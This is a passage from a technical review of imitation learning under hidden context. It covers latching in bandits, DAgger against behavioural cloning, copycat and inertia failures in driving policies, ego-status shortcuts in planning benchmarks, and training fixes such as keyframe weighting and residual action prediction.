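A perfect network with unlimited recordings would therefore learn the 72%. Vuorio and colleagues confirmed this on the bandit used by Ortega and colleagues. They trained recurrent clones on new demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data could not be the cause. The clones closely matched the formula that treats actions as evidence.

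Swamy and colleagues use the term latching for the resulting behaviour, in which the learner settles on an early action and repeats it despite evidence that it is wrong. They regard the copycat problem as the same effect, and the behaviour looks the same, but the causes differ. In the traffic-light example, a better network could have predicted the recordings more accurately by reading the light, whereas here no network can predict the recordings better than the one that latches. Both causes may have contributed in the MuJoCo experiments of Wen and colleagues, whose demonstrators had access to velocities that the learners did not see.

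### How reliable the feedback must be

Whether a learner stays stuck depends on which kind of evidence grows faster. Suppose it keeps pulling the same wrong arm, and consider the odds it gives to that arm against the correct one. Each pull, read as the demonstrator's, multiplies the odds by (1 − e) divided by e/(K − 1), which is 36 in the example. Each negative signal divides them by (1 − f)/f, and each mistaken positive signal multiplies them by the same amount. Since a wrong arm gives a negative signal with probability 1 − f and a positive one with probability f, the average effect on the logarithm of the odds is a fall of (1 − 2f) log[(1 − f)/f] per pull. The learner latches if

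log[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e] > (1 − 2f) log[(1 − f)/f]

Swamy and colleagues don't state this condition, but it follows from their set-up. For five arms and e = 0.1, the left side is log 36, or 3.58 in natural logarithms. The right side is 3.74 at f = 0.02 and 3.27 at f = 0.03, so the threshold is at about f = 0.023. The learner eventually moves off the wrong arm if feedback is right 98% of the time, but not if it is right 97% of the time. At f = 0.3 the right side is only 0.34, so the learner has almost no chance of leaving the wrong arm.

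Latching is more likely when there are more arms, because a pull by an informed demonstrator then rules out more alternatives. It is less likely when the demonstrator is less reliable.

Swamy and colleagues simulated five arms for 2,000 pulls over a grid of values for e and f. A learner that treated its own pulls as interventions matched the demonstrator everywhere except at f = 0.5, where the signal carries no information. A learner that treated its pulls as evidence matched the demonstrator in only some parts of the grid, and a slight change in e or f could switch it between success and failure. Where it failed, it could repeat its first random pull indefinitely and so be right in one run out of five.

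The condition explains why the change is so abrupt. At f = 0.03 the odds in favour of the wrong arm typically grow about 50 trillion-fold over 100 pulls, while at f = 0.02 they shrink about four million-fold. The simulations also match the condition in that the learner can tolerate a wider range of feedback errors when the demonstrator is more error-prone. The exact boundary should differ a little, since these learners sometimes pulled other arms, partly because the experiment added random exploration. Allowing for those pulls raises the threshold at e = 0.1 to roughly 3%.

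Language models show a related effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of their earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were not. The experiment had no informed demonstrator, so it parallels latching but does not test it.

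### Labels on the learner's own pulls

In DAgger, the demonstrator labels states from the learner's own runs, which changes how past actions relate to the demonstrator's choices in the training data. After a random pull and a negative signal at f = 0.3, the demonstrator's label is the same arm only 11% of the time, compared with 72% in the recordings. A network trained on these labels learns not to treat its own pulls as evidence of the context. Ortega and colleagues propose nearly the same procedure, "counterfactual teaching", in which the agent acts, the demonstrator reveals what it would have done, and training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action. They note that covariate shift, the problem DAgger was designed to address, matters less as the learner's predictions improve, but when the context is hidden, the labels are needed however good the model is.

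Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. They measure the gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's average reward per step as runs become very long. For an on-policy learner, which also trains on its own runs, the gap is at most its long-run error multiplied by a limit on how much reward one mistake can lose, like u in the earlier bounds. Early mistakes drop out of the average. For an off-policy learner, which trains only on the demonstrator's runs, the bound adds up the errors from every step, so mistakes made before the context was clear can count for the rest of the run.

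A walk along a cliff shows that the off-policy bound can't be much improved in general. At step t the learner steps off with probability 1/(t + 1), so its error rate tends to zero. But it has only a 1% chance of still being on the path after 99 steps, and it earns no reward after a fall. This example has no hidden context, and labels would not help a learner that had already fallen. The on-policy guarantee is useful only where the learner can recover from mistakes, as in the bandit, where a bad pull wastes only one step. It also assumes that the learner can eventually identify the context from the history, whatever policy it follows.

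### Five steps of history in HalfCheetah and Ant

Swamy and colleagues then tested neural networks on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, which changed from trial to trial. In HalfCheetah, the demonstrator knew the target, but the learner saw only whether it was currently running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, the simulation hid the target from the learner for the first 200 steps and then revealed it.

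Some learners received only the current state, while others used a recurrent network with the last five states and the last four actions. On both bodies, this history lowered the average reward of cloned policies but caused no sharp drop for DAgger. By the end of a run, DAgger predicted the demonstrator's actions better with history than without it. When the Ant target appeared at step 200, every method's error fell, and the on-policy methods' errors fell most.

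These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate latching. The clones had only 25 demonstrations and received their past actions directly, so ordinary copying could account for some of the harm. DAgger started from the same 25 demonstrations but then collected nine more rounds of labelled runs, so the fairest comparison is between versions of one method with and without history. Each average also comes from only four training runs.

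Vuorio and colleagues ran a cleaner test on three control tasks, again with unlimited demonstrations. In the lunar lander task, the hidden context determined which engine each of two controls fired. Recurrent clones did much worse than clones that could see the context, but DAgger did almost as well as the clones that could see it on all three tasks.

### When nobody can label the runs

Ortega and colleagues explain why recorded demonstrations alone are generally not enough, which matters because the demonstrator may not be available later to answer questions. If the learner's first action differs from the one in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a different context. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and observations would have this problem.

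Extra assumptions can make the demonstrations sufficient. Vuorio and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the right policy from infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations if each one repeatedly visits every combination of state and action, because the learner could then work out from any single demonstration how that world responds. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) addresses a further difficulty, hidden noise that affects both the demonstrator's actions and the states. It uses only the older part of the history to separate the effect of the state from that of recent noise.

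Vuorio and colleagues' practical method needs access to the environment but no labels. The agent first acts on its own, and an inference network learns to estimate the context from how the environment responds. The agent never knew the context, so the network can't learn to infer it from the agent's actions. The network then estimates the context in each demonstration, and the policy learns to copy the demonstrator given that estimate. This method matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third.

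GAIL, which also learns from its own runs without labels, did worse than plain recurrent cloning on two of the three tasks. Swamy and colleagues' theorem covers methods of this type, but only if training succeeds in matching the demonstrator's rewards, and GAIL's training is hard to keep stable.

### What an informed demonstrator never shows

On-policy labels also have a limit, since they don't teach the learner to look for information that the demonstrator already has. Suppose a sign shows which of two roads is open. A driver who already knows has no reason to stop and read it, so would never give "read the sign" as the right action. A policy trained with DAgger on this driver's labels would learn to drive past the sign and guess. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) describes this lack of information-gathering as a well-documented failure of learning from privileged demonstrators,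 meaning demonstrators with information that the learner lacks.

Their own experiments concern hidden states that change during a run. They trained demonstrators with full knowledge of three simulated bodies, a walker, a dog and a humanoid, then trained learners that saw only the last few frames. With predictable dynamics, DAgger did best on all three, while cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. These results support Swamy and colleagues outside the fixed-context setting, though they can't show how much of cloning's deficit was due to latching.

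When Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors, giving DAgger more frames did not help, and reinforcement learning from the same frames outperformed it at higher noise levels. Their theory suggests that this happens because random motion keeps renewing the learner's uncertainty about the hidden state, which in a predictable world would shrink as observations accumulate. A demonstrator that sees the exact state therefore keeps choosing actions that the learner cannot reproduce. Training the demonstrator with more motor noise than the learner would face made its behaviour easier to copy, and the learner earned more reward.

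In one study of a language model, learning from its own runs did not prevent the harm. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, used one model as both teacher and student on mathematics problems, and gave the teacher the solution. The teacher's answers were about a seventh as long as the model's normal ones, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared about nine times per answer instead of 180. Cloning 800 of these correct answers cut the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 54.8% to 20.2%, while cloning 800 correct answers written without the solution lowered it only to 51.0%.

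Kim and colleagues then let the student write its own answers and had the informed teacher grade every word, but the AIME score still fell by about 40%. In the bandit, the learner receives signals whatever it does. A student facing a new problem has to work towards the answer, and an informed teacher gives little credit for doubt or checking. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a related limit for one common training loss, under which the best student can only match the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the teacher might have known.

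When the demonstrator's extra knowledge causes problems, one remedy is to remove some of it. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did this for a scripted driver in the CARLA simulator that had been reacting to road users hidden from the learner's sensors. This change and better route information for the learner together produced state-of-the-art driving in the simulator.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had operators steer a robot arm to push a peg into a matching hole. The hole's shape was masked in the operators' video, so they had to feel around for the right angle. A recurrent policy then learned from recordings that kept the unmasked images. After training on a square and a star, the policy inserted two unfamiliar shapes, a plus and an ellipse, in 100% and 96% of attempts. When trained on demonstrations from operators who saw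 everything, it succeeded in 20% and 17%.

This experiment shows that a policy with memory can learn to search when the demonstrator has to search too, but it doesn't test latching, because the learner saw more than the demonstrator. The amount of hidden information also matters. In another version, Zisselman and colleagues added random noise to the operators' video instead of a mask. With moderate noise, the policy succeeded 96% and 79% of the time on the unfamiliar shapes. With the heaviest noise, the operators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the policy's success on the plus fell to 21%.

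## Driving: speed, past motion and the car that stays stopped

Researchers had noticed the copying shortcut in driving by 2005. A car's motion changes slowly because the car is heavy and its driver usually moves the controls gradually. If a driver travelling at 10 metres per second begins to brake gently, at 1 m/s², the car is only half a metre short of where it would have been at constant speed after one second, and 4.5 metres short after three. A policy given only the car's speed can therefore predict the next second of most drives fairly well, without any information about the road. If it is also given the deceleration, it can predict the next second in this example exactly.

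A policy can get this information from past camera frames, a record of where the car has been, or the speedometer. A speedometer reading results from what the driver did with the pedals over the last several seconds, so it can support the same shortcut even though it isn't memory in the usual sense.

### A truck that would turn in circles

In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues (2005) trained a network to steer a 50-centimetre radio-controlled truck around obstacles. A person first drove the truck through parks, gardens and construction sites. The network was then trained on 95,000 pairs of images from the truck's two cameras, and learned to predict the person's steering from one pair at a time.

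LeCun and colleagues decided against giving their network several successive frames, even though these would have helped it pick out nearby obstacles, which shift more than distant ones as the truck moves. Successive frames also show how fast the truck is turning, and because steering is smooth, the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. The researchers argued that the network would simply keep turning at the current rate, and the truck would drive in circles.

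They report no experiment with several frames, so this was a prediction. On 35.8% of test frames, their one-frame network disagreed with the driver about whether to go left, right or straight, but they judged that it would have avoided nearly all obstacles. Many disagreements were harmless, such as turning slightly earlier or passing an obstacle on the other side. If their argument is right, a network with several frames would have disagreed with the driver less often but driven much worse.

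### Hiding the car's own trail

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) gave a driving policy the car's past motion but hid it in half of the training examples. The policy, developed at the self-driving company Waymo, learned from about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a set of overhead drawings showing the road, the traffic lights, other road users over the past second, and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots.

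Bansal and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of a stop sign. In the recordings, a car approaching the sign is already slowing down, so a policy can learn to stop whenever the trail of past positions shows the car slowing down. When that policy drives, nothing makes the car start slowing down, so it never stops. Hiding the trail in half of the training examples makes the policy learn from the sign as well.

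In simulation, the final policy responded correctly in 20 scenes with a stop sign and 20 without one. This is good evidence that the policy responded to the sign, but not that hiding the trail was the reason, because every version tested had the trail hidden in this way. The basic version still hit a parked car in about half of its trials and never recovered when it started off-centre on a bend. Adding artificial deviations from the recorded path, along with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, corrected most of these failures. The basic version nevertheless predicted the recorded drives more accurately than the final one.

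### Past positions in Grand Theft Auto V

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) compared driving policies with and without information about past motion in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained the policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. They added noise to its driving every 30 seconds so that the recordings included recoveries. Each policy received the view through the windscreen and an overhead drawing of the detected cars and pedestrians, then chose among nine combinations of steering and speed.

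In some versions, the overhead drawing also showed the car's own past positions, but these policies received no extra camera frames. Wang and colleagues tested each policy at eight new locations, with ten runs at each location. Each run lasted about ten minutes of game time. If the car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention. The table gives results for drawings that turn with the car and for drawings with north always at the top.

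| Overhead drawing | Past positions | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

Perplexity here is the average negative log-probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action on held-out recordings, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the drop from 0.989 to 0.834 means the typical probability on the demonstrator's action rose from about 37% to 43%. In the simulator, the same change cut the distance between interventions by 46% and nearly doubled the collision rate.

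The runs varied a great deal, but the harm appears with both kinds of drawing. Comparing rows is safer than relying on any single figure, because an average of 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would mean one every 77 metres, which doesn't match a distance of 268.95 if that is also in metres. Adding a road map also shortened the distance, to 218.94 and 213.79, without improving perplexity. Some of the harm may therefore come from extra input in general, though past positions did far more damage than the map.

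Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the demonstrator's data. De Haan and colleagues later cited the same numbers as strong evidence of causal confusion. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because it didn't vary the amount of data or the size of the network.

### The inertia problem

A policy can also get stuck even when its input includes no past frames or positions. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in the CARLA simulator to drive from a single image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". They included the speed because a single image does not show whether the car needs to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

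As in the traffic-light example, a stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policy can learn to apply no throttle at low speed. Once the car stops, for whatever reason, the policy then keeps it stopped because its speed is zero. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a run as an inertia failure if, when time ran out, the car had been stopped with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds. These failures became more common as the training data grew from two hours to 100. In most conditions, the policies drove best when trained on only ten hours. The researchers suggest that the extra recordings contained more of the same common situations and too few new ones. All the recordings came from one simulated town, so the result doesn't show that adding more varied data would also fail to help.

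To reduce the policy's reliance on the speedometer, the researchers trained the image network to predict the car's speed as well as its controls. The network then had to find visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a bend, a clear road or a red light. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car reached its goal in time without a collision, averaged over three rounds of testing.

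| Condition | Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | None | 92 | 97 |
| Training town and weather | Regular | 72 | 83 |
| Training town and weather | Dense | 28 | 42 |
| New town and weather | None | 66 | 90 |
| New town and weather | Regular | 54 | 56 |
| New town and weather | Dense | 13 | 24 |

Speed prediction helped in every condition, but some cars still failed to restart. The results also depended heavily on the random seed. Two policies that differed only in their seed failed in different ways, one mostly by hitting other vehicles and the other more often by stopping until time ran out. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a policy trained too heavily to avoid short-term collisions may also freeze or crawl, so a stopped car isn't always a sign of the speed shortcut.

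### Planning on nuScenes without cameras

The same shortcut distorted a popular test of driving policies, which uses the nuScenes dataset of about 1,000 short scenes of real driving, mainly from Boston and Singapore. A planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and researchers measure how far that path is, on average, from the one the human driver took. They also check whether the predicted path would hit anything. The test is open-loop, which means the planner's output never moves the car.

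Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built AD-MLP, a small planning network that uses no cameras. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. With past positions alone, its average error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration lowered this to 0.49, adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. VAD, a much larger planner that uses cameras, had an average error of 0.37 metres.

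The command makes the task easier than it looks because it is based on where the human driver went in the next three seconds. AD-MLP had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues call their own planner "an impractical toy" and criticize the test.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions too, because a human driver had produced them. Their Ego-MLP keeps only the command and the car's "ego status", which is its velocity, acceleration and yaw angle. "Ego" is the field's word for the car that the policy controls. They also measured how often a predicted path crossed a kerb or other road edge. The table gives averages over the three seconds.

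| Planner | Error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD, ego status and blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |

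Carrying straight on at the current speed gave a lower distance error than either camera-only planner, which the car driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes helps explain. Blanking VAD's cameras raised its error by only nine centimetres, while halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. Without the cameras, the predicted paths also hit more objects and crossed more road edges, but the distance error barely reflects this.

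### Tests in which the planner drives

Bench2Drive tests planners in CARLA on 220 short routes, each with one hazard or other difficult situation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP completed no route successfully and had a driving score of 18.05 out of 100, while the paper's own planner scored 86.97. AD-MLP doesn't use cameras and was bound to fail, so the result shows the weakness of the nuScenes test but not how much planners with cameras rely on ego status.

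More varied recordings can reveal the weakness without a simulator. *ReAL-AD* (2025) found that AD-MLP's average open-loop error on Bench2Drive was 3.39 metres, compared with 0.84 metres for its own planner. In *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP had the highest open-loop error of the planners it tested and also drove the worst.

Planners that receive information about the road provide a better test of the shortcut. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, tested such planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of real driving. In its simulator, the planner drives for 15 seconds while other road users either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. All the planners received a map and the recent movements of surrounding objects, but they received different information about their own car. Higher scores are better.

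| Information about own car | Open-loop | Driving, others replayed | Driving, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| Plus speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| Plus acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| Plus steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

The planner with past motion had the best open-loop score but drove worst by a wide margin. Adding current speed also made the driving worse, though much less. Cheng and colleagues then hid the speed, acceleration and steering angle at random during training. With this change, the planner given all three scored 86.48 with replayed traffic and 80.59 with reacting traffic, slightly above the one given only position and heading. This suggests that the information was useful when it was sometimes hidden during training.

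Cheng and colleagues also shifted the car's starting state at random in training, so that the planner learned to recover from small deviations. With the coordinates re-centred on the shifted car, this raised the position-only planner's score from 71.86 to 85.99 with replayed traffic. The planner with past motion gained nothing from a similar treatment (65.84 to 65.14). It should have improved too if it had only lacked examples of recovery. They conclude that it was extrapolating from its past motion.

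In *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024), however, including the car's history improved open-loop scores, and the version without history failed at turns when it drove. The study also found that a target speed was the most important input for successful driving, so a planner without past motion may still need some indication of how fast to go.

### Scores that reward standing still

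Newer benchmarks try to keep planners from scoring well on ego status alone. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving, discards scenes that a constant-speed prediction nearly solves. It then scores each plan in a short simulation for rule-following, progress and comfort. Other road users in the simulation don't react to the plan.

Even a benchmark in which the planner drives can score a stationary car too favourably. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight planners, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97. The paper's corrected score, which measures comfort over distance travelled, reduced the correlation to 0.06.

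Slow driving can also have little effect on the main driving score. Under the original CARLA rules, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7, so three penalties cut a score of 100 to 34.3. Bench2Drive moves these penalties to a separate efficiency measure (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026) and relaxes the time limit. A car that never restarts still loses points for the unfinished route, but one that hesitates for a long time and then finishes may lose none.

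### Own speed in a 2026 driving model

Current planners differ widely in how much information they receive about the car's past. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that most imitation planners leave out even the car's current speed and steering. It cites Diffusion Planner, whose driving score on nuPlan fell by nearly ten points when it received such inputs. By contrast, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, receives recent frames from four cameras and a history of the car's motion.

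In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested which of these inputs determine Alpamayo's plans. On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's motion history changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Relative to the history, the cameras had much more influence on steering than on distance. A second set of 120 clips with unusual events, such as roadworks and crowds of pedestrians, gave nearly the same result, with a ratio of about 12.

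They then placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in CARLA. A simple classifier could tell almost without error from the model's internal image representation whether an obstacle was there, but 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways in one test, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

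The model also failed in simulated reconstructions of real scenes. In 24 scenes where it had to brake for a vehicle that had stopped ahead, it slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with a run where the vehicle drove on, and it hit the vehicle in 13. It hit none when Cercola and colleagues gave it the obstacle's exact position and nudged each path away from a collision while the model was generating it. The model could therefore brake in time, but the images didn't influence its speed enough.

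This looks like the inertia problem in a moving car, where the model keeps driving because it was already moving. The experiment shows how strongly the model depends on its motion history, but not whether it would drive better without it. Cercola and colleagues didn't retrain the model, and removing an input it has always received may itself cause odd behaviour. They point out that ordinary recordings rarely reveal the fault because human drivers seldom get that close to a stopped car at speed.

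### Past images without past motion

Most of this evidence concerns the car's own motion. In the GTA V and nuPlan comparisons, the planner's view of other road users stayed the same, so the results are not evidence against using past camera frames or the past movements of other cars. *ChauffeurNet* made a similar distinction, hiding the car's own past positions but keeping the recent positions of everything else.

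Li and colleagues tested the effect of past images separately on nuScenes, using a simple camera-based planner. Adding four past frames reduced its average error only from 0.57 to 0.55 metres and its collision rate from 0.73% to 0.59%, while road-edge crossings rose slightly. Adding ego status (the car's measured motion) as well cut the error to 0.35 metres. On these recordings, past images helped the planner far less than ego status did. The comparison can't show whether past images would make the planner's driving worse, because it never drove.

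Policies can still learn the shortcut from past images, as the frame-replacement test by Chuang and colleagues showed. A video contains the car's own motion along with everyone else's, so designers can't remove the car's motion as easily as they can a speedometer reading.

An alternative, used in *Not All History Helps* (2026), is to select what the planner remembers and add extra guidance during training. On nuScenes, this planner had a 5.0% lower error and a 21.5% lower collision rate than MomAD, an earlier planner, averaged over predictions of one to six seconds. These results also come from recordings. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) instead processes the scene separately from the car's own motion, and tests how much false speed readings change the plan.

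### Learning from the planner's own driving

If the harm comes from training on the human's motion and driving on the planner's own, training in a simulator should reduce it. Canevaro and colleagues tested this on nuPlan with a small network that receives the car's current speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. The network drives in a replay of a recorded scene and learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. At each step, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

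r_t = w · exp(−a · d_t / s_t) + (1 − w) · exp(−b · |v_t − v*_t|)

Here d_t is the distance between the car and where the human driver was at that moment, s_t is how far the human moved during the step, and v_t and v*_t are the speeds of the car and the human. The constants a, b and w set how strongly each difference lowers the reward.

This reward discourages the policy from staying stopped. In behavioural cloning, failing to set off at a green light counts as only one frame of error. In the simulator, the car stays at the line while the human's recorded position gets further away, and the reward falls until the policy learns to set off. If the car strays too far from the recorded path, the run ends with a penalty.

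In traffic that reacted to the car, the same network scored 32.36 when trained by cloning and 86.51 when trained by reinforcement learning. Part of this gap comes from a weak baseline, since better-developed cloned planners scored between 77 and 83. Canevaro and colleagues also found that information about the car's current motion helped the planner trained in simulation, although it hurt planners trained on recordings alone. They then added the car's motion to the input of networks adapted from three earlier planners and retrained them in the simulator. Scores rose by 1.3, 5.3 and 3.3 points, but other parts of the planners changed too, so the gains can't be attributed to that input alone.

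This is the best evidence among these studies that a planner can use its own speed without being misled by it, but it covers only current motion, not past positions or images. *Lao Siji* (2026) tested training a camera-based planner, adapted from the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, on its own driving. Five rounds of this training raised the planner's score by 0.142 over training on recordings alone, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. In a version trained without targets from a teacher, the planner's own runs added 0.111, but most of that gain disappeared without the loss on those samples. The planner had to be trained on what to do in the situations it had reached, as in DAgger. The study didn't compare policies with and without history, or test whether this kind of training can teach braking.

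## Training methods that weaken the previous-action shortcut

Most methods for stopping a policy from copying its previous action use only recorded demonstrations, because many robots have no simulator good enough to learn in and few demonstrators can spend days labelling a learner's mistakes. Some change how much each frame counts in training, while others change what the network predicts or which inputs it can use.

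### Extra weight on changes of action

Keyframe-focused imitation, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives more weight to the frames where copying fails. To find them, it first trains a small network ψ to predict the demonstrator's next action from past actions alone, without any images. It then records that network's squared error on every frame, the action prediction error:

APE_t = (ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t)²

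This error is high when the action changes in a way that past actions did not predict, as when a driver sets off at a green light. The actual policy π then trains on a weighted error:

minimise Σ w_t × (π(o_{t−k}, …, o_t) − a_t)²

For driving, w_t is 5 for the 10% of frames with the highest APE and 1 for the rest. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset, and they add no computation when the finished policy runs.

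Suppose a driving log has 10,000 frames and the driver's action changes in 100 of them. As in the traffic-light example, copying the previous action is wrong only on those 100 frames, so its average error is 0.01, while a policy that responds to the road has an average error of 0.03. If 1,000 frames, including all 100 changes, are given five times the weight, the total weight becomes 9,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 14,000, and the error of copying rises to (5 × 100)/14,000, or about 0.036. The other policy's error stays at 0.03 because it is spread evenly across the frames, so the policy that responds to the road now has the lower training error.

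The weight can be too small or too large. With a weight of 3, copying would still have the lower error, at 0.025. With a weight of 100, the 9,000 ordinary frames would make up only 8% of the total weight, so the policy could get them wrong with little effect on its loss. Wen and colleagues found that a policy trained with too large a weight sometimes failed even to stay in its lane.

Tests of the method covered 100 routes through heavy traffic in CARLA. The table gives the percentage of routes completed, first for policies that also received the car's speed and then for policies that did not.

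| Policy | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Seven frames | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Seven frames, keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| DAgger, 120,000 labels | 35.2 | 28.3 |

When the policy received the speed, weighting removed the harm from the extra frames but gave no clear gain over a single frame. Wen and colleagues suggest that the recordings, which come mostly from light traffic, contain little besides speed that is worth remembering. Without the speed, the policy needed its history, and weighting raised its success by 11 points. The action predictability ratio fell from about 2.2 to 1.2, so the weighted policy still acted a little more predictably than the demonstrator.

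Without the speed, the weighted policy also had a lower unweighted error on the training frames, 0.017 against 0.022 for the policy trained the ordinary way. This is surprising because ordinary training minimises the unweighted error. The network could evidently represent a policy that fitted the recordings better than copying the previous action did and also drove better, but ordinary training did not produce it.

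Other ways of choosing which frames to weight did worse than no weighting. Giving more weight to rare actions cut success with speed to 20.3%. Boosting, which repeatedly adds weight to the frames that the current policy gets wrong, cut it to 3.0%. Keyframe weighting could also fail on noisy recordings, because a demonstrator's slip looks like a change of action and would count five times as much as an ordinary frame. Wen and colleagues raised this risk but did not test it.

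### A separate stream for the change in action

Chuang and colleagues changed the network instead of the weights. Their method, residual action prediction, splits the policy into two streams. The memory stream receives all seven frames and learns to predict the residual r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}, the change in the demonstrator's action. While the driver holds the throttle steady, the residual is zero whatever the throttle setting, so knowing the previous action barely helps to predict it. The policy stream receives only the latest frame and the memory stream's internal features, m_t, and predicts the action a_t.

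During training, a stop-gradient between the streams lets errors in the final action update the policy stream but not the memory stream. Those errors therefore can't train the memory stream to pass on the previous action.

The aim is to make m_t as informative as possible about the next action, beyond what the previous action already reveals. Information theory writes this quantity as I(m_t; a_t | a_{t−1}). It is hard to compute directly, so Chuang and colleagues raise a lower bound on it:

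I(m_t; a_t | a_{t−1}) ≥ H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m_t)

H measures the remaining uncertainty about the residual. The bound holds because a_t and r_t determine each other once a_{t−1} is known, and knowing a_{t−1} as well as m_t can't increase the uncertainty about r_t. Training can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on the recordings, so predicting the residual more accurately raises the bound.

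In heavy traffic, without speed as an input, the method raised the share of routes completed from 34.1% to 52.0%. In a town not in the recordings, it raised the share from 15.3% to 25.7%. In Chuang and colleagues' frame-replacement test, the keyframe-weighted policy wrongly switched to stopping in 23% of cases, compared with 41% for the ordinary policy and 16% for Chuang and colleagues' own policy.

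The ablations only partly support the explanation. The memory stream alone completed no routes, so the policy needs the current frame. Removing the stop-gradient lowered success to 45.0%, and training the memory stream to predict the next action lowered it to 41.3%. But when the memory stream learned to predict the previous action, which it was supposed to leave out, the policy still completed 47.0% of routes, 13 points more than the ordinary policy. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the streams apart rather than from the residual target. Past-token prediction, a later method for diffusion policies, deliberately trains the policy to predict past actions.

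### A first guess from the current frame

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) proposed priming, which gives the network an easier alternative to copying the previous action. One network predicts the action from the latest frame alone. A second network receives that prediction and the full history, so it can still use the past to improve on the prediction when it chooses the final action. Both learn from the demonstrator's actions.

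The first guess adds no information, since the second network also sees the latest frame. The theoretical argument is that it helps because neural networks behave roughly like linear functions of their inputs early in training. They therefore tend to find solutions that are simple in terms of those inputs, and a solution that uses the ready-made guess is very simple.

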